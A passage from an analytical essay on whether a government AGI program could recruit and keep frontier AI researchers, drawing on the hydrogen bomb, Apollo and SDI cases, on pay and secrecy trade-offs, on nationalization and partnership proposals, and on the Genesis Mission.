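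Some scientists whom the draft couldn't reach declined to join despite the war. Wheeler himself had hesitated until the spring of 1950, when Niels Bohr asked him in Copenhagen whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb. He went to Los Alamos, found too few theorists there, and decided to "take the work to the men" by opening a branch of the project at Princeton. In March 1951 he asked Feynman, his former student, to join it, and put the chance of war by September at 40 percent or more. Feynman, who was planning a year in Brazil, declined, even though the Princeton branch let people join without moving to the remote mesa at Los Alamos.

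It is less clear whether the refusals slowed the project down. Los Alamos already had a staff that wanted to do this work, partly because Bradbury had announced in May 1946 that from September the laboratory would stop paying for departing staff to travel home. This forced the undecided to choose, and those who stayed were mostly committed to weapons research. When Bethe visited around 1 April 1950 and defended the advisory committee's view, he met "almost universal hostility", he recalled in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1989), an essay he wrote in 1954. The laboratory was also growing. Its Theoretical Division had shrunk from more than 30 scientists to eight in 1946, but it grew from 22 to 35 during 1950. Bethe attributed this growth to the large number of physicists whom universities had trained since the war.

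Bethe also argued that extra people would not have helped before 1951, because Teller's original design was wrong. Calculations by Ulam and by Fermi, who had come to Los Alamos to help despite his earlier refusal, support him on the design. But Bethe was answering critics who accused Oppenheimer's side of delaying the bomb, so he had a reason to play down the shortage of people, which Wheeler called terrifying. Feynman or Schwinger might have found the better design a year earlier, or they might have spent that year improving the bad one. The laboratory set off the first full-scale hydrogen explosion on 1 November 1952, less than three years after Truman's announcement.

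### Apollo

The Apollo program recruited far more people than the hydrogen bomb program did, with far less resistance. In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade.

NASA, the civilian space agency, grew from 10,000 employees in 1960 to 36,000 by 1966, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. Its contractors' workforce grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Contractors accounted for about 93 percent of the added workers. Companies such as Grumman and North American Aviation already had teams that designed aircraft and missiles, and NASA paid them to design spacecraft. Engineers at these companies could join Apollo without changing employers, moving or accepting a government salary.

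NASA also acquired much of its own expertise by absorbing existing teams. It started in 1958 with the staff of an older aeronautics agency, then took over Wernher von Braun's rocket group from the Army. According to *Organizing for Exploration*, a little over 80 percent of its engineers and scientists in the 1960s and 1970s had worked with the organizations it absorbed. Apollo is therefore weak evidence that a government can assemble a new team from people who have not worked together.

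With a few exceptions, NASA's scientists and engineers left building the spacecraft to contractors. They planned the program, awarded the contracts and checked the results, which annoyed those who wanted to do research, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*. NASA still needed people who understood the work as well as the contractors did to judge what it was buying. A state AGI program that left the research to the labs would also need such people, and would have to offer excellent researchers a job that was mostly supervision.

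NASA had more trouble with pay than aerospace companies did. In 1962 senior officials told Kennedy that the gap between government and private salaries was one of the most serious obstacles to hiring and keeping first-class scientists, engineers and administrators. The law that created NASA did allow it to pay 260 people outside the normal civil-service grades, and later in 1962 Congress accepted the principle that federal pay should be comparable with private pay for similar work. But the gap was much smaller than the one in AI. The top civil-service grade paid $18,500 at the start of 1962, and aerospace companies were not offering engineers ten times as much.

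The draft, which continued throughout the 1960s, may have helped Apollo a little. Young engineers at aerospace companies could often get a deferment for their work, which gave them another reason to stay as the Vietnam War grew. But the contractors had done most of their hiring by 1965, before the largest draft calls, so the draft can't account for most of Apollo's success.

For some of the staff, the goal itself was a large part of the attraction. Von Braun wrote in 1962 that developing space flight had been his group's single long-range objective since its early days in Berlin in 1930 (American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn*). Kennedy offered to fund work they had wanted to do for thirty years. Nobody else in America was going to send von Braun's rockets to the Moon, so his enthusiasm raised M without improving his outside offer. Some AI researchers feel as strongly about AGI, but they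 can already pursue it at a frontier lab.

Unlike the staff of a secret weapons project, Apollo's staff could also tell their families about their work, publish many of their results, list the work on a résumé and watch it on television. They did not have to worry that the government would use what they built to destroy a city. NASA could also hire foreigners. When Canada canceled a fighter plane in 1959, about 30 engineers from the plane's manufacturer joined the group that planned America's first crewed spaceflights.

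This openness lowers R, the burden of restrictions. In the first example, the state had to pay the hypothetical researcher 90, including 20 to make up for the restrictions, so an equally attractive program without them could hire her for 70. This saving helps explain the appeal of calls for an Apollo-style AI program. But NASA lost little by letting the world see a Moon rocket, whereas a state AGI program that published its training methods would let every rival with enough chips use them.

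Apollo also had a bounded goal, which made the program easier to join but, toward the end, harder to plan a career around. NASA's budget began to fall in fiscal year 1966, three years before anyone walked on the Moon, according to a NASA history of its Apollo-era engineers.

### The boycott of "Star Wars"

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon known as Star Wars. In the spring of 1985 its science office began recruiting university researchers and quickly received about 3,000 inquiries. Officials presented the inquiries as overwhelming support, which provoked physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois to organize a boycott.

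Their pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and urged others to do the same. According to the pledge, researchers who took part would lend their universities' names to a program of dubious scientific value just when it was seeking more money from Congress. The organizers hoped to persuade the public and Congress to withdraw their support, so the boycott could have worked even without causing a shortage of scientists.

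By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today. John Kogut, one of the organizers, said that 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had joined (Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*). He later counted nearly 7,000 signers in more than 110 science departments (Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*).

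Many of the signers thought the shield was dangerous and would also fail. The Princeton physicist Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate, called it "hare-brained nonsense" in *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the program, paid for a poll of 549 American physicists, in which 67 percent said SDI was very unlikely to be able to defend the whole population (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986)). Such doubt makes refusal easier, since a physicist gives up little by staying out of a project he expects to fail, but few AI researchers can dismiss AGI as unworkable.

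There is no sign that the boycott left SDI short of staff. Its chief scientist, James Ionson, said that the pledge would have no impact whatsoever. He had an interest in saying so, but Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who spoke for the pledge, also conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it". Congress gave the program plenty of money to pay them, about $2.8 billion for fiscal year 1986, which was roughly twice the previous year's amount. Most of it went to companies and government laboratories rather than to the university departments where the organizers were collecting signatures.

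The work also attracted people. According to The Scientist's *So They Say*, it offered a brilliant researcher some of the hardest problems in physics, a defensive purpose that eased the conscience, and funding on a scale not seen since Apollo. About 90 scientists signed a statement in favor of SDI (Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*). One of them was John Wheeler, who had run the hydrogen bomb work at Princeton 35 years earlier. Ninety is far fewer than 6,500, but the program needed people who would do the research, whether or not they signed a statement.

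Some people at the laboratories doing the work also had doubts. In June 1986, current and former scientists and engineers at government and industrial laboratories told Congress of their "serious concerns" in *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress*. Peter Hagelstein, whose X-ray laser had helped to inspire SDI, resigned from the Livermore weapons laboratory. One such resignation could harm the program more than hundreds of signatures from people who had never planned to apply. Nobody seems to have measured whether the program had to settle for weaker researchers. SDI never produced the shield Reagan described, but this is weak evidence about the quality of its staff, because the critics had argued that no staff could build one.

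Some people may also have signed the pledge without feeling strongly about it. Jack Ruina, an engineer who was himself deeply worried by SDI, warned in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* against pressuring colleagues to refuse its money. In a department where three quarters of the professors had signed, a junior colleague might well have found it easier to sign than to explain why they hadn't.

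Whether a similar boycott would hurt a state AGI program depends on how many other people could do the work. SDI drew on a large industry of defense engineers. An AGI program would have 300 posts and, by the earlier estimate, 486 suitable American citizens to fill them. If 57 percent of them made such a pledge and kept it, 209 would remain, too few to fill the posts even if all of them accepted.

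### The cases side by side

The table splits the hydrogen bomb project at the start of the Korean War, because its recruiting conditions changed so much then. The entries are rough judgments.

| Program | War | Draft | Rival employers | Competitive pay | Agreed threat | Secrecy | Recruiting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1943–45 | Yes | Yes | Mostly other war work | Yes, matched old salaries | Yes | Strict | Filled its key posts, and few scientists left |
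| Los Alamos, 1945–46 | No | Winding down | Many | Not at first | No | Strict | Lost about two thirds of its staff |
| Hydrogen bomb, January–June 1950 | No | Inactive | Universities and industry | Probably | Disputed | Strict | Had a willing staff, but leading theorists refused |
| Hydrogen bomb, June 1950–52 | Korea | Yes | Universities and industry | Probably | Less disputed | Strict | Some of those who had refused joined |
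| Apollo, 1961–69 | Vietnam, mainly after 1965 | Yes, with deferments | Many became contractors | Yes at contractors, less so at NASA | Partly | Low | Recruited several hundred thousand people |
| SDI, 1985–86 | No | No | Many | Yes | Disputed | Mixed | Widespread boycott, but no known shortage |

Apollo shows that the American government can staff an enormous technical program without a total war. SDI shows that a program can go ahead when most of the leading academics in its field refuse to take part, as long as other people can do the work. Anyone who says that a state AGI program must fail because prominent researchers oppose it has to explain why AI is different. It may be different because so few people can train frontier models.

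We can't tell from the table which conditions mattered most. Even if each of the six were simply present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table has only six rows. The conditions also tend to occur together. War in the 1940s brought the draft, a more widely accepted threat and fewer private jobs, and the Korean War brought the first two again in 1950. The rows aren't independent either, because many of the same physicists appear in the first four, and what they did in 1950 depended partly on what they thought of their work in 1945.

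The results also can't be compared directly, because Apollo needed hundreds of thousands of competent engineers and technicians, while Bradbury was looking for a few dozen theorists. A state AGI program would depend on a few hundred researchers, so its search would resemble Bradbury's more than NASA's. His experience suggests that such a program could get willing staff from the start and still fail to attract some of the people it wanted most.

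None of these programs had to recruit people whose employers were paying them ten times the top government salary for nearly the same work. The closest case was in 1945, when universities drew physicists away from Los Alamos with better salaries, and the laboratory kept some of its people by repeatedly waiving the wartime pay rules. According to the Manhattan District, other scientists turned down higher offers because they liked the work, believed the country needed it, felt loyal to the laboratory or loved the surrounding area. Those reasons could outweigh a professor's higher salary, but the later programs don't show whether they could outweigh $2 million a year.

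## Ways of organizing a program and the staff each could keep

The civilian scientists who stayed at Los Alamos after the war worked for the University of California, not the Army, so the government could fund a secret weapons laboratory without making its physicists government employees. A state AGI program could copy this arrangement. It could also take over existing AI labs, tighten its control over them, or partner with them, and each choice would change what researchers are offered.

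### The university as employer

The Army needed an employer for Los Alamos that professors would accept. Under a contract effective from January 1943, the University of California hired and paid the civilian staff and bought the equipment, and the government covered the cost. The Army told the university's regents very little about the laboratory's purpose. A physicist from Princeton or Cornell moved from one university's payroll to another's and could expect to move back. Chicago and Columbia ran research laboratories on similar terms, while industrial companies ran the plants.

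At a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns and pays for the laboratory, but a university or company runs and staffs it. Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories work this way, including Los Alamos. The University of California expected to give up Los Alamos after the war, but it ran the laboratory alone until 2006 and still belongs to the partnership that runs it now.

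Civil-service pay rules do not cover the staff of these laboratories. The contractor compares its pay with that of similar employers, and the department approves the overall plan. The resulting salaries are fairly close to the government's. An experienced scientist at Los Alamos earns very roughly $120,000 to $250,000.

A separate law caps how much the government will reimburse a contractor for one person's pay, at about $671,000 in 2025. A contractor that pays someone more must cover the difference itself. But agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need, so a state AGI program might be able to pay researchers $2 million without a new pay law, if Congress provided the money. The program would have no shares to offer, but it could promise a large bonus to anyone who stayed four years. This would encourage people to stay much as unvested stock does,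 although the bonus could not rise sharply in value as stock can.

### How one recruit brings the next

Oppenheimer began with people he knew. In the summer of 1942 he gathered a few theorists in Berkeley, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Robert Serber, to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. All three moved to Los Alamos the following spring. Physicists from Wisconsin brought two particle accelerators to the laboratory, and Harvard gave up its cyclotron to it.

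Secrecy made these personal ties more valuable. A recruiter could not say much about the work in advance, so a candidate had to judge it by who was asking and who had already agreed. If Bethe had joined, a candidate could infer that the problem was probably serious and the colleagues would be good. Scientists also knew better than Army officers which 25-year-olds were worth recruiting.

A small change in one person's conditions for joining a program can determine whether anyone joins. Suppose the first of five researchers will join alone, the second will join once one colleague has, the third needs two colleagues, the fourth three and the fifth four. All five end up joining. But if the first researcher also wants one colleague there before she commits, nobody joins.

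A state should therefore put a lot of effort into its first few recruits. It can't just buy them, because colleagues treat a respected researcher's decision to join as evidence about the program. If she joined for $75 million, they learn mainly that the program pays well.

Security rules can also keep one recruit from drawing in the next. The Army refused to let David Bohm, one of Oppenheimer's students, go to Los Alamos because of his Communist ties. If the second of the five researchers is a foreign citizen who can't get a clearance, the third sees only one colleague inside and stays out, and so do the fourth and fifth, even if all three are Americans.

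### A new government laboratory

If Congress set up an AGI laboratory from scratch, a contractor would probably recruit better than a federal agency, partly because it could pay more. The ethics law that might make a federal employee sell her OpenAI shares also does not apply in the same way to a contractor's staff, though the contract would have its own conflict-of-interest rules. A recruit from OpenAI would lose her unvested shares whichever employer she joined.

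Nearly all the technical staff would need clearances, because the laboratory's main product would be secret. The most likely recruits are scientists already at the national laboratories, professors short of computing power, and researchers who have already earned enough money and think the public should own AGI. Few of the scientists and professors have trained a frontier model.

Hiring would also make the laboratory hard to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that governments could look for secret AI projects by tracking whether experts have stopped publishing or disappeared from public view.

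Few advocates of a state program defend this version. Even the U.S.-China commission, which wanted something like the Manhattan Project, asked Congress to authorize multiyear contracts with AI companies. Sam Altman has shown some sympathy for public ownership. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes him in March 2026 saying it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path. He did not say whether he meant a new government laboratory or a nationalized OpenAI.

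### Taking over the existing labs

A government that merged or seized the frontier labs would get teams that already work together, but it would have to decide what to do about the staff's shares. Anthropic's founders and employees alone held stock worth $433 billion after its first day of trading. If the state bought them out at that price, many could afford never to work again. Taking the shares without paying would give the people it most needed a serious grievance.

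Companies that buy startups partly solve the problem of keeping key employees by paying them over several years, and only if they stay. A government could do the same, and it would probably keep many people until the last payment.

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects fear to bring the labs into a government program. In *Situational Awareness* he recalls how Americans went from ignoring Covid to shutting down the country within weeks in early 2020. He predicts a similar turn after a frightening demonstration of AI, perhaps a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself. Scientists, executives and officials would then agree that superintelligence was close. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, much as they accepted voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023, and researchers would feel a duty to serve. He thinks life at the secure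 site "won't be so bad", because the same small circle of people would be there, talking about AGI and office politics at weekends as they do in San Francisco.

This is plausible for officials, since Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks in 2020. The evidence about researchers is much thinner. Aschenbrenner reports that most of his San Francisco friends thought a government project was obviously coming once they considered it. But a researcher can expect the government to take over her lab and still plan to resign when it does. The 2023 commitments required little of the companies and almost nothing of individual employees.

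In a more worrying footnote, he writes that a chief executive who used superintelligence to seize power would not need the staff's cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of them. A government that waited until then would not need their cooperation either.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and would rather halt frontier AI than race to build it. They propose research into inducements that might bring companies into a national project, including money, help with security, less bureaucracy, more computing power and data, patriotism and legal requirements. Most of these would work better on a company's board than on its engineers. Even if the board trades the company's independence for more computing power, engineers who dislike the new owner can leave for other jobs.

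#### Two arguments for nationalization

In August 2026, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who also criticized star salaries in AI, argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies may never make a sustainable profit, because models are expensive, go out of date within months and face free competitors. Under their proposal, the government would turn the companies into public agencies if investors gave up on them. Research would go to something like the national laboratories, and local or regional utilities would run the data centers.

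Schneier and Sanders would pay staff on the civil-service scale. Anyone dissatisfied could leave for the remaining private labs, if those could still afford much higher pay. In return, employees would regain the public mission that both companies started with. The proposal is more reasonable because it would take effect only after a crash, when pay elsewhere would have fallen for everyone. But Google and Meta have other businesses and might survive a crash well enough to hire the best people. Schneier and Sanders cite the national laboratories as their model, though nearly all of those avoid civil-service pay.

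Their plan is also not a state AGI program. They call AGI a fanciful and antisocial goal and want the agencies to make AI useful instead. An agency with that aim could manage without some of the most expensive researchers. Investors have not rejected Anthropic so far, judging by its first day of trading.

Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, called in November 2026 for the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without waiting for a crash. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) insists that the owners should get nothing. He wrote it partly to correct readers who had mistaken his original column for a bailout plan. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, so the owners would certainly sue.

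Ackerman's main target is a handful of very rich executives, but thousands of employees hold shares too. A researcher who earns $2 million a year, $1.5 million of it in stock, would lose three quarters of her pay. Ackerman also has little sympathy for researchers who keep building technology they think could kill everyone. He praises Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September over that danger, for having the moral rigor to stop. Mass resignations might be welcome on that view, but they would leave the government owning companies that could no longer develop new models.

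### Control with the staff left in place

The United States has usually bought strategic technology rather than taken over the industry that makes it. Every tank and missile depends on electricity and steel, but the government never ran a Manhattan Project to produce either. The military keeps the last few steps secret, such as the design of a stealth bomber, and leaves most of the supply chain unclassified. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controlled so much of the process of making them.

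If AI models are like electricity, they become weapons only when someone combines them with secret data and equipment. The state could then buy models from private labs without recruiting the people who train them, and give security clearances only to the people who adapt the models for military use. Claude reached classified networks in roughly this way.

Whether the state can avoid vetting and monitoring researchers depends on which step is hardest to copy. A spy who copies a frontier model's files needs only enough chips to run it, whereas one who steals a jet engine still needs a factory to make more. If the model itself is the main secret, the state has to protect the lab where it is trained, which means vetting and monitoring the researchers too.

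Soft nationalization is meant to provide this protection without changing anyone's employer. Besides requiring approval for large training runs, the government could set security standards, limit who may use a model and take seats on company boards. Researchers keep their salaries, their shares and most of their colleagues. Proponents think a full takeover is unlikely because the companies are worth trillions of dollars, American politicians generally prefer markets, and the government mainly wants control over a few dangerous uses.

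Only staff on sensitive projects would need clearances at first, but this could still split teams. American companies generally may not turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it, so a foreign researcher could be leading a project when a new security rule bars her from it. Researchers excluded this way and people who object to military work would be the most likely to leave. Most others would have little reason to, especially if rival labs had to follow the same rules.

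Public shareholding is the part of soft nationalization that has advanced furthest in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50 percent of the big AI companies, and President Trump then spoke warmly of a "partnership with the American public" (Dolan, *Automatic for the people?*). The administration later moved to take 5 percent of OpenAI, according to the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) counts such stakes, along with subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts, as nationalization that has already begun. He thinks a small non-voting stake could even help the companies by increasing public trust in them.

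A small government stake would hardly affect recruitment. Suppose OpenAI created new shares equal to 5 percent of the enlarged total and gave them to the government for free. A researcher who receives $1.5 million a year in stock would lose $75,000 a year. Under a 50 percent stake on the same terms, she would lose $750,000 and might look for work at a startup too small for the law to cover.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes outright ownership and equity stakes. He argues that officials would start choosing which firms and technical methods deserve support, that companies would focus on pleasing politicians, and that a government with power over AI models could use it to control speech. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

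Thierer doesn't discuss staff, but two of his points are relevant to staffing. Many leading researchers want to follow their own technical ideas, so political control over methods would raise R even if pay stayed the same. He also reports that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government shareholder under similar pressure might find it just as hard to close a failing AI project and move its researchers to a better one.

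Soft nationalization may not last. If officials became frightened enough of superintelligence, they might attempt a full takeover despite the cost and legal difficulty. Employees who expect this may value their shares less today, and some may sell early and leave.

### Partnerships

In a public-private partnership, companies employ the researchers, and the government pays for part of the work, secures it and decides some of its uses. Aschenbrenner prefers this arrangement. He points out that Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner, and he expects AI companies to return to civilian products once the danger has passed. Researchers could keep shares in a company with a commercial future, which no government laboratory can offer.

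The most detailed plan is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge. He proposes an American-led project with democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. He models it on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and several partner countries. The project would begin with one pilot cluster and one training run, grow if that went well, and absorb the remaining private and national projects only later.

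Belfield chose a partnership partly because almost all the talent is in a few companies, and Britain and Canada could contribute more. He wants the companies' "active and willing" help and thinks they must be able to profit, since much of their employees' pay is in shares. If the United States excluded its allies, they might build a rival project with their own researchers, which would give those researchers another outside offer.

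He also expects full protection against foreign spies to severely hurt recruitment, retention and the speed of research. A researcher might have to answer questions about her finances, drug use and sex life, get permission to attend conferences abroad, and work in a cramped, windowless room without her phone or the usual messaging software. He proposes that the government impose the rules on all competing companies at once and help them comply. Researchers then couldn't escape the rules by changing labs, though they could still leave frontier AI.

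Starting with a pilot would help recruitment in a way Belfield does not mention, because a researcher could join for a single training run, see what the restrictions were like and go back to her company. But private labs would keep competing for her until the project absorbed them. Belfield ranks an allied project as less feasible than a purely private or national one, and notes that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

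#### The Apollo version

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, want a more open program modeled on Apollo. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argue that secret, centralized development would destroy public trust in AI, much as the bomb damaged trust in nuclear power. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of national output a year, which Chessen and Martell put at $100 billion today. They would spend the money on education, civilian uses of AI, safety research, shared data, energy and technical approaches that companies neglect.

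The article has no plan for hiring or paying the staff. The closest it comes is a story about Martell's mother, who earned a mathematics degree in 1962 on a scholarship linked to Apollo. Scholarships can enlarge a profession, but they take years, and a student who starts in 2027 will not be ready to train a frontier model in 2028.

Their interest in neglected approaches is more promising for recruitment. A researcher who thinks today's language models are a dead end may get little support at a frontier lab, so she has weaker outside offers and more reason to join a public program that backs her idea. The program could find good people this way, and most would not need clearances. Mainstream work would be harder to staff so openly. Chessen and Martell expect a model's training to cost up to $100 billion by 2027, and they want to protect such models from theft as national assets. The people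 who trained them would presumably face much the same vetting as Belfield describes.

### One researcher and six offers

The participation inequality allows a rough comparison of these forms. Take the researcher with a $2 million outside offer and assume, as before, that full secrecy costs her $400,000 a year and that refusing carries no penalty. Assume also that her best remaining job would pay $1 million if the state took over every frontier lab, and that soft nationalization would cost her $100,000. The last two numbers are invented.

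| Offer (millions of dollars a year) | W | R | A | M needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New laboratory, civil-service pay | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| New laboratory, contractor at the reimbursement limit | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Takeover of every lab, civil-service pay | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Takeover of every lab, old pay kept | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Partnership with a secure site | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
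| Soft nationalization | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

A complete takeover that keeps the old pay looks easiest to staff. The researcher would stay even if she disliked the program as much as a $600,000 annual pay cut. But a person who stays despite disliking the program may not work very hard, and the result holds only if she has no better option at home or abroad. If a foreign lab offered her $2 million, the M needed to keep her would rise from −0.6 to 0.4, the same as in a partnership.

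Under soft nationalization, a researcher gives up almost nothing, but the state gets less control. It can block a dangerous release but can't easily tell her what to invent. A partnership gives officials more say over the work but requires her to work at a secure site, and a committed researcher could plausibly give up $400,000 to take part. Most of the difference between a partnership and a new laboratory is in pay, which a government could change.

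### What the Genesis Mission has done

The Genesis Mission is the closest existing program to a partnership of this kind, though it has a different purpose. On 22 July 2026, the Energy Department announced its first 278 projects after a call for proposals. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* puts the available research funding at $293 million. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives a much larger figure because it covers the whole government.

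The teams come from universities, companies and national laboratories. The US Department of Energy says that its institutions and those of its nuclear-weapons arm lead 87 of the projects, so others lead the remaining 191. MIT (2026) reports that its researchers will contribute to 15 projects. In December 2025 the department also announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

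Most of the projects use AI to speed up other sciences. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a team led by Idaho National Laboratory that hopes to halve the time it takes to develop nuclear reactors (Nuclear News, *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*, 2026). First-phase grants are smaller, at $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months' work (Cummings, *DOE Commits $293 Million to Genesis Mission AI Research Awards*, 2026). Some of the money may never arrive, since the US Department of Energy (2026) warns that it can still cancel negotiations with the teams it has selected.

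An earlier round came closer to building AI itself. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) describes a consortium that will develop "self-improving AI models" with the department's data and computers. But the models are for science, engineering and energy research, and the consortium draws on people who know those fields.

The response to the Energy Department's call for proposals, the largest in the department's history, shows that many scientists want money and computing power for their research. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said it proved that America has no shortage of talented scientists. But a chemist at MIT who wins a grant keeps her job, her students and her freedom to take other work, so A barely enters her decision, which is mainly about whether the money is worth the paperwork.

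To build AGI, the government would need to pay frontier researchers to spend most of their working time on the program. At $2 million a year, one researcher would cost $1.5 million for nine months, twice the largest first-phase grant. Spending the whole $293 million on researchers would employ 146 of them for a year and leave nothing for computers.
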